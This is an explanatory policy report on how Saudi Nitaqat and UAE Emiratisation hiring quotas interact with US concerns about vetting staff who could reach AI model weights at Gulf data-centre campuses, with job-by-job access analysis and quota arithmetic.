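# Workforce nationality, security clearance and hiring quotas at AI campuses in the Gulf

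## Which jobs at an AI campus give access to model weights

An AI campus is a site with one or more large data centres where companies train AI models or run them for customers. US technology companies are setting up such campuses in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). To run a model at a campus, a company has to put the model's weights there. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

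The state hosting the data centre wants its own citizens to get the jobs. Saudi Arabia grades private employers by their share of Saudi staff under a system called Nitaqat. In January 2026 the Saudi labour ministry opened a new phase that aims to add 340,000 private-sector jobs for Saudis over three years, according to Jadwa's *Saudi labor market update 2025* (2026). The UAE's equivalent policy is Emiratisation, and a company that misses its target pays a monthly sum for each Emirati it is short, according to the UAE government's *Emiratis employment in private sector*.

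The owner of the weights wants people it trusts in jobs with access to them. RAND, a US research institute, wrote in 2024 that stealing the weights gives a thief "direct access to the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Part of the danger comes from insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it, willingly or under pressure. Many in the United States conclude that the sensitive jobs should go to Americans vetted by the government or an employer.

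The two demands conflict only in jobs that give some access to the weights, and many jobs on a campus give no access or only indirect access.

### Where a data centre holds the weights

The operator is the company that runs the computing systems, and it often does not own the building. It keeps the weights as files on storage servers. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a single data-centre drive can hold several times that. The files are encrypted, so someone who removes a drive cannot read them without the key, which a careful operator keeps in a separate system.

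To run the model, a server has to decrypt the weight files and load the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. A large model is split across several accelerators, and a busy service runs many copies, so the weights can be in the memory of many machines at once. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the host machine (the general-purpose computer that sends data to the accelerators) can read what passes through it. Confidential computing, a newer approach, aims to keep the data encrypted until it is inside protected hardware.

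*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sites that must withstand the most capable states, calls for a strict form of this, in which only the accelerator decrypts the weights. It still treats accelerator memory as exposed, because the chip holds the data unencrypted while it computes, so it also calls for tamper protection there. It notes that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The chip's maker therefore does not undertake to defend against a technician with physical access to the server.

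Operators keep backup copies of the model in case a drive fails or a fire breaks out, and during training they also save the partly trained weights at intervals. Old drives waiting to be destroyed may hold copies too. The model's developer can keep the master copy and the backups in the United States, which leaves fewer copies to guard abroad. But a campus that runs the model for users needs a working copy on site.

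### What each job can reach

Thiergart and colleagues propose that an organisation assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, according to how much access it gives to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. They leave the detailed definitions to a separate document. The table applies the reasoning behind their controls to eight ordinary data-centre jobs. It assumes a commercial site with encrypted storage and only partial protection of data in use. A site built to the draft standard would give each worker less access to model weights.

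| Job | What the person can reach alone | What a colleague's help adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster or cloud administrator | Weights on any server that the software does not close to administrators; often the logs as well | A key administrator can open the encrypted copies |
| Identity and encryption-key administrator | Accounts, permissions and keys, though not always the files | A cluster administrator can supply the files |
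| Remote-hands technician | Servers, drives and cables; a stolen drive is normally unreadable | A key administrator can make the drive readable |
| Equipment vendor's engineer | The same hardware, plus diagnostic tools and the low-level software that starts the machine | An administrator can approve an altered component or update |
| Power and cooling staff | Electricity and cooling, and so the power to stop the campus; normally no data | Someone with server access can turn a maintenance visit into a way in |
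| Badge-office staff | No data; the list of who may open which door | A technician or outsider can enter on a genuine badge |
| Guard | Doors, cameras and alarm response; no login | A technician can carry equipment in or out unchallenged |
| Cleaner | Rooms, with or without an escort; no login | An insider can use the cleaner as a courier |

Administrators have by far the most access. Their privileged access lets them change systems, read protected data or grant access to others, and they can copy weights without touching a machine. Giving the servers and the keys to different people doesn't help if one small team does both jobs, or if a cluster administrator can reset a key administrator's password. In either case, the two roles listed separately in the table are effectively one. The usual remedy is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive command. Thiergart and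 colleagues emphasise it for operations on the weights and their keys, citing the limits of private vetting as one reason.

A two-person rule assumes that the two people are independent. The US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. But rotation does little if the same government can put pressure on everyone in the pool, for example through their residence permits or families. In the Gulf, this applies both to a team of host-state citizens and to a team of foreigners whose right to stay depends on the host state.

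Remote-hands technicians replace drives, reseat cables and restart unresponsive machines under the direction of engineers elsewhere. A technician who tries to steal weights alone will mostly get hardware with encrypted contents. The risk is greater when the machine is running, because the weights are then in its memory, and greater still if the engineer sending the instructions is involved in the theft. An honest technician may be unable to tell a harmful work order from a routine one. Vendor engineers are a harder case because they bring tools and replacement parts that the operator's staff may not be able to inspect fully. The draft standard would require continuous escorts in the protected halls for vendors and everyone else below its top tier.

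Power and cooling staff can do great damage without access to any files, because a long outage stops the operator from using the model. Thiergart and colleagues include availability among the things to protect, along with secrecy and integrity. These staff also have a possible route to the data, since electrical supply lines can carry traces of what the machines are computing. The draft calls for dedicated power conditioning for this reason. Reconstructing a model's weights from such traces would be far harder than copying a file.

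The badge office and the guards matter because they decide who else gets in. A wrongly issued badge can get someone past a good lock, though a second check at the door, such as a fingerprint, limits the harm if a different office controls it. The draft standard adopts the response times in US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which are five minutes after an alarm where protected material lies open and 15 where it is locked away. On a quiet night, the guard who responds may be the first person into the hall, with nobody there to act as escort. A cleaner can do little under an attentive escort. A cleaner with unescorted access, meaning permission to enter a controlled area without an approved person alongside, has much the same physical opportunity as a technician but less skill to use it.

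Administrators have the widest access to model weights, but they can work from another continent, so an operator can move their jobs to the United States. Technicians, guards, cleaners and power staff must work on the campus. The host state's hiring rules apply most directly to these on-site jobs, in which a single person usually has less access.

### Citizenship, US-person status, vetting and clearance

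Discussions of "trusted staff" often conflate tests that measure different things. Citizenship, the basis for hiring quotas, is a legal tie to a state. Employers can check it quickly, but they can't learn about a person's debts, conduct or contacts from a passport.

"US person" is a category in US export law that is wider than citizenship. Boston College's *Key Definitions* defines US persons as citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees, people with asylum and other protected individuals, as well as companies incorporated in the United States. NIST's *U.S. person* quotes the narrower wording of the arms-export rules, which centers on permanent residents and protected individuals. Under a Justice Department rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*, anyone in the United States counts, even a citizen of a "country of concern". A Chinese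 engineer on a work visa in Seattle is thus a US person under that rule but a foreign person under export law, so a contract that reserves a job for "US persons" needs to specify which rule it means.

Vetting is any background check by an employer or a state. An employer can check identity, past jobs, criminal records and references as far as local law allows. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the one US clearance applicants fill in, with interviews for the two most sensitive tiers and fresh checks every 13 to 18 months, but they call private vetting inherently limited. A company cannot search intelligence files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified threat information that governments have. An employer may therefore find nothing suspicious about an applicant whom a foreign intelligence service has approached.

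A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may see classified information. It usually rests on a deeper inquiry than an employer can make, but it doesn't establish that the person can be trusted in general. Confusingly, Thiergart and colleagues call their own top tier a "clearance", although a company would grant it without government backing.

A person's status can differ from one test to the next. An Indian engineer with a green card who takes a job in Riyadh is a US person under US export law but a foreigner in Saudi labour statistics. Her employer may have vetted her well, but she could not get an ordinary US security clearance because she is not a US citizen.

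### Why an AI company cannot clear staff at will

Individuals cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own, according to the *FAQs* of DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles clearances for contractors. The employer must first decide that the person needs classified information to work on a classified contract, and the government then decides whether the person is eligible.

Before that, the employer needs its own government approval. Under the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a company cannot apply for itself. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* requires the sponsor to justify the need for classified access. The company must also be organised under US law, located in the United States or its territories, and free of foreign control that the government judges incompatible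 with the national interest. A Saudi or Emirati company that owns the building and employs its guards cannot meet those conditions.

Under the eCFR rules on contractors' employees, an approved company may only request clearances for the minimum number of people the work needs, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". Non-citizens can receive a limited authorisation in rare cases, when they have urgently needed skills and no suitable American is readily available, but it never covers top-secret or intelligence information.

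The weights of a commercial model are a trade secret. Unless the government classifies them, the people who guard or service them do not need access to classified information for that work, so it gives no grounds for a clearance. An AI company with a classified contract may well have cleared staff, and these provisions do not stop it from posting one of them to Abu Dhabi. But it could not obtain clearances for a whole shift of technicians merely because they work near commercial weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government or a new law to close this gap.

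### The likely holder of many posts

Foreigners fill most private-sector jobs in both host states. In Saudi Arabia they held 9,794,634 of 12,256,541 such jobs (80 percent) in the second quarter of 2025, according to the official statistics in GLMM's *Saudi Arabia population employed in the private sector by nationality*. Social-insurance records for the start of 2026, reported in Akhbaar24's *3 ملايين سعودي و11 مليون مقيم مشتركين بالتأمينات الاجتماعية*, put the share at 78 percent, or 10.8 million of 13.9 million insured workers. Those records include some public employees, which lowers the share.

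The balance has since moved slightly towards Saudis. Al-Eqtisadiah's *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة* (2026) reported that a record 2.65 million Saudis held private-sector jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Martin's *Saudi's expat workforce shrinks for the first time* (2026) reported that the number of employed foreigners, excluding domestic workers, fell by 16,000 in the same quarter. That is a very small change in a foreign workforce of nearly ten million, and job losses in construction drove it.

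Emiratis are a much smaller minority in the UAE's private sector. Dubai Eye's *Emiratis working in UAE private sector exceeds 190,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that the labour ministry counted more than 190,000 of them in the first half of 2026. Their share has to be estimated, because Gulf News' *UAE workforce jumps 12.4% in 2025 as new firms surge, MoHRE says* gives the ministry's growth rates for the whole workforce but no current total. Statista's *Total number of non-national employed workers in the private sector* (2023) put foreigners at about 4.79 million in 2020. Even against that old number, today's Emiratis would be under 4 percent. The ministry says the workforce doubled between 2021 and 2025, so their share is probably nearer 2 percent, with foreigners holding about 98 percent of private jobs.

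These shares cover whole economies, including construction, shops and hotels, so a data centre may have a different mix. No public staffing record shows the nationalities at a Gulf AI campus. The statistics also count Americans as foreigners, though Americans can be only a small fraction of totals this large. The other foreigners are third-country nationals, citizens of neither the host state nor the United States. A technician, electrician or cleaner on the campus is likely to be one of them, unless a rule reserves the job for someone else.

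Migrant workers do not add to the employer's count of local citizens. Most have no green card and no realistic path to a US clearance, so the employer's own vetting is the only one of the four tests they can pass. For a technician recruited from Kerala or Manila, that vetting depends on police and employment records in a country where neither the operator nor the host state has authority.

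## Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas applied to an AI campus

Saudi Arabia limits how far employers can rely on foreign workers. The Nitaqat program sets a minimum share of Saudis for a company's whole staff, and separate quotas set minimum shares within particular professions, such as engineering. Each employer on an AI campus has to meet both, which limits how many posts it can keep for Americans or other foreigners it has vetted.

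### How Nitaqat grades an employer

The labour ministry first sorts employers by economic activity. It now uses 41 activities, up from 37, according to Clyde & Co's *The first Saudisation updates of 2026* (2026). For each activity it then works out the share of Saudis that an employer of a given size needs to reach each of four bands: low green, medium green, high green and platinum. An employer that falls short of low green is red. The current formula is in the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *الدليل الإجرائي برنامج نطاقات المطور* (2026), the procedural guide to the programme:

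*y* = *m* × ln(*x*) + *c*

Here *y* is the minimum percentage of Saudis for a band, *x* is the number of employees, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ministry sets the constants *m* and *c* for each activity and band. In most activities the required share rises with company size, but more and more slowly. For many activities *c* goes up each year, and the ministry has published the values of *c* for 2026, 2027 and 2028.

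"IT infrastructure" is the activity that best fits a data-centre operator, since the ministry's *Annex of Saudization ratios of Newly Established Primary Activities* (2021) puts web hosting and data processing there. Other activities could also apply. The fuller Arabic version, *ملحق نسب التوطين على الأنشطة الرئيسية المستحدثة لقطاع الاتصالات وتقنية المعلومات* (2021), puts AI technologies under "IT solutions" and a registration category for cloud services under "communications solutions". The percentages in both annexes are out of date, but the ministry still uses the same activity names.

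An IT infrastructure company with 100 employees needs at least 35 Saudis to be in low green in 2026. For that band, *m* is 3.61 and *c* is 17.77, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the minimum is 34.4 percent. With 34 Saudis, the company would be red. Under the ministry's 2021 percentages, the same number would have put it in medium green.

An employer rated red cannot bring in foreign workers on new visas, transfer them from other employers or renew the work permits of those it already has. It also cannot bid for government contracts, and its foreign staff can move to a competitor without the employer's consent, according to Interesse's *Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat 2026 Update*. An operator that had spent months vetting foreign technicians could therefore lose them for hiring too few Saudis elsewhere in the company.

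An employer in low green can renew existing permits, but the ministry stops accepting its applications for new visas. A campus that still needs to recruit abroad has to reach medium green, which for the same 100-person company means 41.3 percent, or 42 Saudis.

The requirements differ widely among the companies that may share a campus. The table gives the minimum Saudi share of the workforce for a company of 100 people in each activity, calculated from the ministry's constants.

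| Activity | Low green, 2026 | Medium green, 2026 | Medium green, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT infrastructure | 34.4% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| IT operation and maintenance | 38.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% |
| IT solutions | 36.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Communications solutions | 37.8% | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| General operation and maintenance | 17.8% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Cleaning | 10.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Security guards | 76.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

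About three in four of a guard company's employees must be Saudi, while a cleaning company can recruit almost nine in ten of its workers abroad. If an operator contracts out cleaning or the upkeep of its cooling plant, those workers count towards the contractor's quota, which has a lower minimum than the operator's. The Nitaqat quotas therefore steer Saudis towards guard posts and the operator's own payroll, and leave much of the cleaning and general maintenance to third-country nationals.

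The ministry introduced the current phase on 26 April 2026, according to EY's *Saudi Arabia introduces next phase of Developed Nitaqat framework* (2026). Since 15 April, it has counted towards the quota only Saudis whose contracts are on Qiwa, its online labour platform, according to Zawya. A Saudi who earns between SAR 3,000 and SAR 4,000 a month counts as half an employee, and one who earns less than SAR 3,000 (about $800) does not count at all, according to Vialto Partners' *Next phase of Developed Nitaqat Programme* (2026). These rules make it harder to meet the quota with people who are employed only on paper.

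Other counting rules also make the quotas easier to meet. Citizens of the other Gulf Cooperation Council states count as Saudis, so an Emirati engineer in Riyadh helps the employer's score. Interesse adds that Saudis who work remotely count as regular employees. An operator can therefore meet part of its target with people in sales, finance or a distant office who never enter a data hall.

### Quotas for particular jobs

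An employer in the platinum band can still break a profession quota, because the ministry enforces the two systems independently. But the penalties overlap, so an employer that misses a profession quota can also lose access to recruitment, transfers and permit renewals.

Since 30 June 2026, private employers with five or more engineers have had to fill 30 percent of those posts with Saudis, up from 25 percent. Ministry teams have begun checking compliance, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *Saudi Arabia Raises Engineering Saudization Rate to 30%*. A Saudi engineer counts toward the quota only if he or she earns at least SAR 8,000 (about $2,130) a month and is accredited by the Saudi Council of Engineers. These conditions and the 46 job titles covered are listed in Assolombarda's *Guida operativa Decisione sulla saudizzazione delle professioni ingegneristiche* (2026), an Italian business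 association's unofficial translation of the ministry's guide.

The list includes electrical, mechanical, electronics, automation and power-generation engineers, as well as specialists in heating and air conditioning, so it covers much of the engineering behind a data centre's power and cooling. No job title on the list refers to networks, computers or data centres. One entry in the Italian version reads "website design engineer", but this is a mistranslation, because the ministry's *Procedural Guide for The Decree on Engineering Profession Saudization* (2024) lists that entry's code under landscape engineers.

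Network and computer staff come under an older quota. In October 2020 the ministry ordered every company with five or more people in information and communications technology (ICT) jobs, whatever its main business, to fill a quarter of those jobs with Saudis, according to the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Enacts New Localization Rules for the ICT Sector* (2020). To count toward the quota, Saudis had to earn at least SAR 7,000 a month as engineers or SAR 5,000 as technicians. Saudi Gazette's *Over 30 IT professions set for Saudization* (2020) listed computer engineers, network engineers, network technicians and technical support specialists among the jobs covered.

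The ministry has since raised the quotas for many other professions, but the ICT rate still appears to be 25 percent. The ICT quota probably covers cluster administrators and remote-hands technicians, though the newspaper's examples include neither title. Employers are unlikely to avoid the quota by changing a job title. Under the engineering quota, at least, the ministry looks at the work a person does as well as the title, and it penalises employers who give a foreigner the tasks of a covered job under another name.

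Technicians who work on electrical equipment may instead come under a quota for engineering technicians. Amlak's *Emiratization of 30% engineering technical professions begins to support national cadres*, whose headline mistakenly uses the name of the UAE's policy, reports that the ministry has applied a 30 percent rate since July 2025. Amlak describes the covered jobs as construction specialities, so it is unclear how far the quota applies to work in a finished data centre. Akhbaar24's *رفع نسبة توطين 94 مهنة فنية هندسية إلى 35%* (2026) reports that the rate will rise to 35 percent for 94 technician jobs on 9 May 2027.

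Some of the highest quotas apply to staff who never log in to a server. Since 31 May 2026, employers with three or more procurement staff have had to fill 70 percent of those jobs with Saudis, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia begins enforcing 70% Saudization in procurement jobs* (2026). These jobs include purchasing managers, warehouse keepers and logistics managers. On an AI campus, these staff may choose the suppliers of replacement parts and store hardware before technicians install it, so they could let an altered component through. From 14 February 2027, a 70 percent quota will also cover project management directors, engineers and specialists, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to impose 70% localization on project management roles* (2026).

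In April 2026 the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development added 69 administrative support jobs to those with a 100 percent Saudi quota. The category includes secretarial work, translation and data entry, and Interesse notes that the rule applies even to an employer with a single worker in a covered job. If the clerk who issues badges at an AI campus has one of the listed titles, the operator could not hire a foreigner for the post, even one who passed its vetting.

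### How many posts an employer can reserve

An American company might want to close some jobs to Saudis because of its own security policy or the terms of a US export licence. Simple arithmetic shows when it can do so and still meet a quota. Suppose it has *N* jobs in a profession, the quota is *q*, and it closes *R* of the jobs to Saudis. Saudis can then hold at most *N* − *R* jobs, while the quota requires at least *qN*. The company can satisfy both only if *N* − *R* ≥ *qN*, which rearranges to:

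*R* ≤ (1 − *q*)*N*

A company with 40 engineers and a 30 percent quota needs 12 Saudi engineers (*qN*) and can reserve at most 28 posts.

The ministry's rounding rule makes a difference when a company has few engineers. The ministry rounds to the nearest whole person, with exact halves going up. In the worked example that Assolombarda translates, 30 percent of 51 engineers is 15.3, so the company needs 15 Saudis. For a company with 8 engineers, 30 percent is 2.4, so it needs 2 Saudis and can reserve the other 6 posts for non-Saudis. Without rounding, it could reserve only 5.

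The engineering quota applies only to companies with at least five engineers, so a company with four can reserve all four posts for non-Saudis. Hiring a fifth engineer raises the required number of Saudis from zero to two, because 30 percent of five is 1.5, which is rounded up.

This gives a company a reason to split up its staff. One company with 40 engineers would need 12 Saudis among them, but ten companies with four engineers each would need none. The ten would have to be separate legal entities, because the ministry counts all of an entity's sites together. They would also be awkward to run, since four people can barely keep one post staffed around the clock. A single small subsidiary for the most sensitive work, such as managing encryption keys, seems more practical. Even then, the owner would have to check the threshold for each profession. A new finance quota, for example, applies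 from two staff (Nagraj, 2026, *Saudi Arabia tightens rules to boost employment of citizens in finance jobs*).

The same inequality applies to a whole company if *q* is its Nitaqat percentage, and the limit is often tighter there. Suppose the 100-person operator has 40 engineers, 40 ICT staff and 20 other employees. The profession quotas let it reserve 28 engineering posts and 30 ICT posts, leaving 12 engineering and 10 ICT posts for Saudis. But it needs 42 Saudis to reach medium green and keep recruiting abroad, so all 20 other employees would have to be Saudi. In 2028 it will need 46, so it will have to open at least four of the reserved posts to Saudis even if neither profession quota changes.

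The operator can fill more of its posts with foreigners by moving some of the jobs abroad. Administrators who work in the United States for the US parent company are not employees of the Saudi company, so its quota calculation excludes them. If all 40 ICT staff are in Saudi Arabia, the operator must employ 10 Saudis and can give the other 30 posts to foreigners. If it moves 20 of the posts to the United States, it needs only 5 Saudis for the 20 that remain, and foreigners can hold 35 of the 40 posts.

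*R* includes only jobs closed to every Saudi, so it depends on how each restriction is worded. US export law counts green card holders as US persons, so a Saudi citizen with a green card could fill a post reserved for US persons and would count towards the quota, though there may be few such candidates for a technician's job in Riyadh. The only Saudis who can fill a post that requires US citizenship are those who are also US citizens, and a post that requires a US security clearance is even harder to fill with a Saudi.

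The inequality tests only compatibility with the quotas, not whether Saudi law would let an employer turn away a qualified Saudi because of nationality. An employer that reserved 28 of 40 engineering posts would meet the quota but might still face a complaint from a rejected applicant or pressure from the ministry.

### Exemptions and the choice of employer

Saudi Arabia has created or proposed several special regimes for foreign companies. Whether one of them removes the quotas at a campus depends on which company employs the staff.

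The best-known exemption from Saudization comes with a regional headquarters licence. The government offers foreign groups that set up a regional headquarters in the kingdom ten years' relief for that office. The licence covers managing and supporting the group's business in the region, but not running a commercial data centre. A regional head of security could work under it, but the technicians and guards would normally work for a different company, which would have to meet the quotas.

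The cloud computing zone is one of the kingdom's special economic zones, which have their own rules to attract investors. In February 2026 the Saudi tax authority proposed that companies carrying out qualifying activities in these zones should have enough full-time staff there in person, according to Regfollower. This would limit a cloud company's freedom to run a site in the zone entirely from abroad. Any relief from Nitaqat would have to come from the zone's labour rules, not from this proposal.

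The draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi communications regulator put out for comment in April 2025, would let some data centres in Saudi Arabia operate under a foreign state's law. Its main purpose is to reassure foreign governments and companies about who has legal power over their data. Foreign law could govern a centre's data without governing how it hires staff, so a campus would be exempt from Nitaqat only if the final law, or an agreement between the two states under it, also covered employment.

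Humain, an AI company controlled by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, is the local partner of xAI and Amazon in plans for AI computing in the kingdom. The partners' announcements in 2025 centred on chips and power capacity. The quotas depend on which company will employ the administrators and technicians, which cannot be inferred from those figures.

If Humain employs the on-site staff and rents out computing, the staff count towards Humain's quotas, and Humain, as a state-controlled company, has strong political reasons to hire Saudis. The American partner could then keep the administrators' jobs in the United States, but it would need contract terms to influence which technicians Humain hires. If xAI or Amazon employs the staff through a Saudi subsidiary, it chooses them and has to meet the quotas itself. Under either arrangement, any contractors would be separate employers, each with its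 own band.

### The Saudi case for quotas

The government's first argument for the quotas is that Saudis need jobs. ASG reported that when the ministry introduced the ICT quota in 2020, unemployment among Saudis had risen above 15 percent in the pandemic, and more than half of the new jobs in one quarter had gone to foreigners. The ministry now presents its target of 340,000 more jobs as part of Vision 2030, the national plan to diversify the economy, according to Arab News' *Kingdom aims to localize 340k jobs with new phase of 'Nitaqat'* (2026).

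IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia raises Saudisation target to 30% for engineering professions* (2026) credits the quotas with helping to raise Saudi employment in private companies and cut unemployment to record lows, but notes that the policy still faces structural limits. The quotas' own effect is hard to isolate because the government was also spending heavily on new industries and paying part of some Saudis' wages. A large data centre offers few permanent jobs for its cost, so an AI campus can add little to Saudi private-sector employment nationally.

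The argument about skills fits a campus better. A quota gives a foreign operator a reason to train local engineers even when bringing in experienced ones would be easier. According to Okaz, the labour minister, Ahmed al-Rajhi, said in January 2026 that earlier phases had proved that Saudis could excel in many professions, and that the new phase balances their employment with the growth of private companies. The ministry says it considers the supply of graduates and jobseekers when it sets a profession's rate. If there are still too few specialists, an operator can satisfy Nitaqat by putting its Saudi employees in less technical jobs, but it cannot satisfy the engineering or ICT quota that way.

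Another argument for quotas is that they could give Saudi Arabia more control over the campus. If only foreigners know how to run it, their employer or their government could stop it by calling them home, leaving Saudi Arabia with buildings and chips it could not use. Saudi administrators and engineers would reduce that risk, but a Saudi quota does not cover administrators' jobs that the operator has moved to the United States. To gain real control, Saudi Arabia would need its citizens in the posts with privileged access.

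## Emiratisation and the staffing of Stargate UAE

The UAE requires private employers to hire far fewer citizens than Saudi Arabia does, and those that fall short mainly face a monthly charge. At Stargate UAE, a large AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company builds the site and American companies operate it. Whether the quota applies to each company depends on where it has registered the entity that employs its staff.

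### The quota and the charge for missing it

An employer on the UAE mainland with 50 or more workers must raise the Emirati share of its skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, one by the end of June and the other by the end of December. The UAE Government set this pace to reach a total increase of ten points by 2026. On 30 October the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation reminded employers that they have until 31 December to complete this year's increase.

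Every six months, the ministry requires companies to fill another 1 percent of their skilled jobs with Emiratis. A company with 500 skilled jobs, 10 of them held by Emiratis, therefore has to hire five more in that period. Ahmed's *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline* describes the step as a 1 percent increase in the number of Emiratis in skilled posts, which is easy to misread as 1 percent of the Emiratis already in those posts.

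The ministry classifies which jobs are skilled, according to Middle East Briefing's *UAE Emiratization 2026*. Its skilled category almost certainly includes administrators, engineers and technicians but not cleaners, while the status of guards is less clear. An employer in the UAE can therefore add foreign cleaners without raising its target, unlike a Saudi employer under Nitaqat.

The UAE charges employers for each Emirati they should have hired and did not. The charge began at AED 6,000 a month and has gone up by AED 1,000 a year. Reports in 2026 gave two monthly figures, AED 9,000 and AED 10,000, which apply to different years. In June the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation put the charge for 2026 at AED 10,000 (about $2,720) a month, or AED 120,000 a year. Ata's *Dh108,000 fine per unfilled job* reported that the ministry was collecting AED 108,000 for each post missed in 2025,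 which is AED 9,000 a month.

Since 1 July 2026 the ministry can exclude Emiratis paid less than AED 6,000 a month from an employer's quota count, according to Akhter and Mustafa (2026), in *The MoHRE has raised the minimum wage for Emirati citizens*. Temporary staff count if they have a work permit and belong to a pension fund, and an employer that loses an Emirati has two months to find a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Recent clarifications on Emiratisation compliance and quota calculations*.

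Some employers hire Emiratis only on paper. The ministry found 377 such cases at 266 companies in the first half of 2026, and the fine can reach AED 100,000 per case, according to The National's *UAE detects 377 fake Emiratisation cases at 266 private companies* (2026). The ministry can also downgrade an offender in its classification of companies and make it correct its records, according to *MoHRE urges firms to meet Emiratisation targets ahead of June 30* (Rasheed, 2026). The practice seems to be declining, since *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation* (Khalil, 2026) reported a 34.5 percent fall in violations in 2025. On an AI campus, a sham employee would also be a security problem if the badge office issues passes to everyone on the payroll.

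Employers that artificially shrink their target, for example by cutting their workforce or reclassifying employees, face separate fines. Trends MENA lists these as AED 100,000 for a first violation, AED 300,000 for a second and AED 500,000 (about $136,000) from the third onwards. An operator that relabelled its technicians as unskilled workers would risk these fines.

The ten-point goal expires at the end of 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have announced a general target for 2027. Ruya Careers' *Minister confirms news as June 30 deadline approaches* reports that the labour minister, Abdul Rahman Al Awar, told the Federal National Council, the country's consultative assembly, that Emiratisation would continue at the same pace after 2026. That statement seems to date from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what the 2027 rule will be.

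A new rule, which applies only to private healthcare, requires half of a provider's yearly increase in Emirati staff to be in specialised jobs such as doctor or nurse, according to Ahmed in *UAE mandates more Emiratis in healthcare roles*. Zawya reports that the ministry will check compliance from the beginning of 2027. If the ministry extended this approach to computing, an operator would have to put some Emiratis in technical posts and could no longer meet its whole target with staff in finance or personnel.

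### The free-zone exemption

The UAE has dozens of free zones, districts whose own authorities license companies and try to attract foreign investors. Clyde & Co's *Emiratisation in the UAE* (2022) explains that the Emiratisation quota covers only employers under the labour ministry's jurisdiction, meaning those outside the free zones. LY Lawyers trace this limit to Ministerial Resolution 279 of 2022, which applies to establishments registered with the ministry. According to Middle East Briefing, free-zone companies are exempt "for now", but the authorities encourage them to hire Emiratis voluntarily.

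A free-zone company applies to its zone's authority for its employees' work permits and residence visas, according to the UAE Government's *Laws applicable on free zones employees*. In most zones, federal labour law shapes the employment rules. Two financial zones have their own employment rules, and one, Abu Dhabi Global Market, is in the same emirate as Stargate UAE.

The exemption depends on whether the employer is registered on the mainland or in a free zone. The campus announcements name G42, OpenAI and Oracle, but this does not settle the question because a corporate group can have companies in both. Two technicians in the same hall could therefore work for the same group while only one of them raises its Emiratisation target. Whether the exemption applies may also differ between the building's owner, the operators and the contractors that supply guards and cleaners.

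Washington and Abu Dhabi have also discussed "data embassies", which EnterpriseAM describes as cloud zones exempt from local data laws. Such an exemption would not by itself release anyone from a hiring quota.

### An example with 120 skilled jobs

A mainland company at the campus that has 120 skilled jobs and has been subject to the quota since 2022 would need Emiratis in about 12 of those jobs, or 10 percent, by the end of 2026.

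Rounding may raise the required number of Emiratis slightly above 2 percent of a company's skilled jobs. Shuraa's *Emiratisation UAE* puts the requirement at one Emirati for a company with up to 50 employees and two for a company with 51 to 100. If the pattern continues, a company with 120 skilled jobs would have to add three Emiratis a year instead of 2.4, or 15 over five years.

If the company had hired no Emiratis, it would owe AED 1.44 million a year for a shortfall of 12 people, or AED 1.8 million (about $490,000) for a shortfall of 15. The cluster will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), so even the larger charge is less than 0.002% of that. The charge alone gives a company of this size little reason to put anyone it distrusts in a sensitive job.

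A company could also comply without opening its sensitive jobs to Emiratis, because the Emiratisation rule sets no separate minimum for engineers or network staff. All the Emiratis could work in purchasing, legal affairs or public relations. By the inequality used for the Saudi quotas, the company could keep 108 of the 120 posts for non-Emiratis if it needed 12 citizens, or 105 if it needed 15.

A company that first comes under the rule in 2026 might have an even smaller target, about three people, because the yearly wording suggests it would start with one year's increase. An operator would need to confirm this with the ministry.

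Splitting the staff among affiliated companies could also lower the number of Emiratis required. DLA Piper reports that the ministry counts each establishment separately when affiliates transfer employees between them. Three companies with 40 workers each would fall below the threshold of 50. They might still be subject to a lighter rule, which required companies with 20 to 49 workers in 14 chosen sectors to hire one Emirati by the end of 2024 and another by the end of 2025.

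Companies also have reasons to comply beyond avoiding the charge. Those that exceed their targets can get discounts of up to 80 percent on ministry fees and priority in government procurement. The procurement priority matters to an operator that hopes to sell computing to Emirati agencies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company also has political reasons to hire citizens.

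### Who does which job at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster and the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to come online that year. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site.

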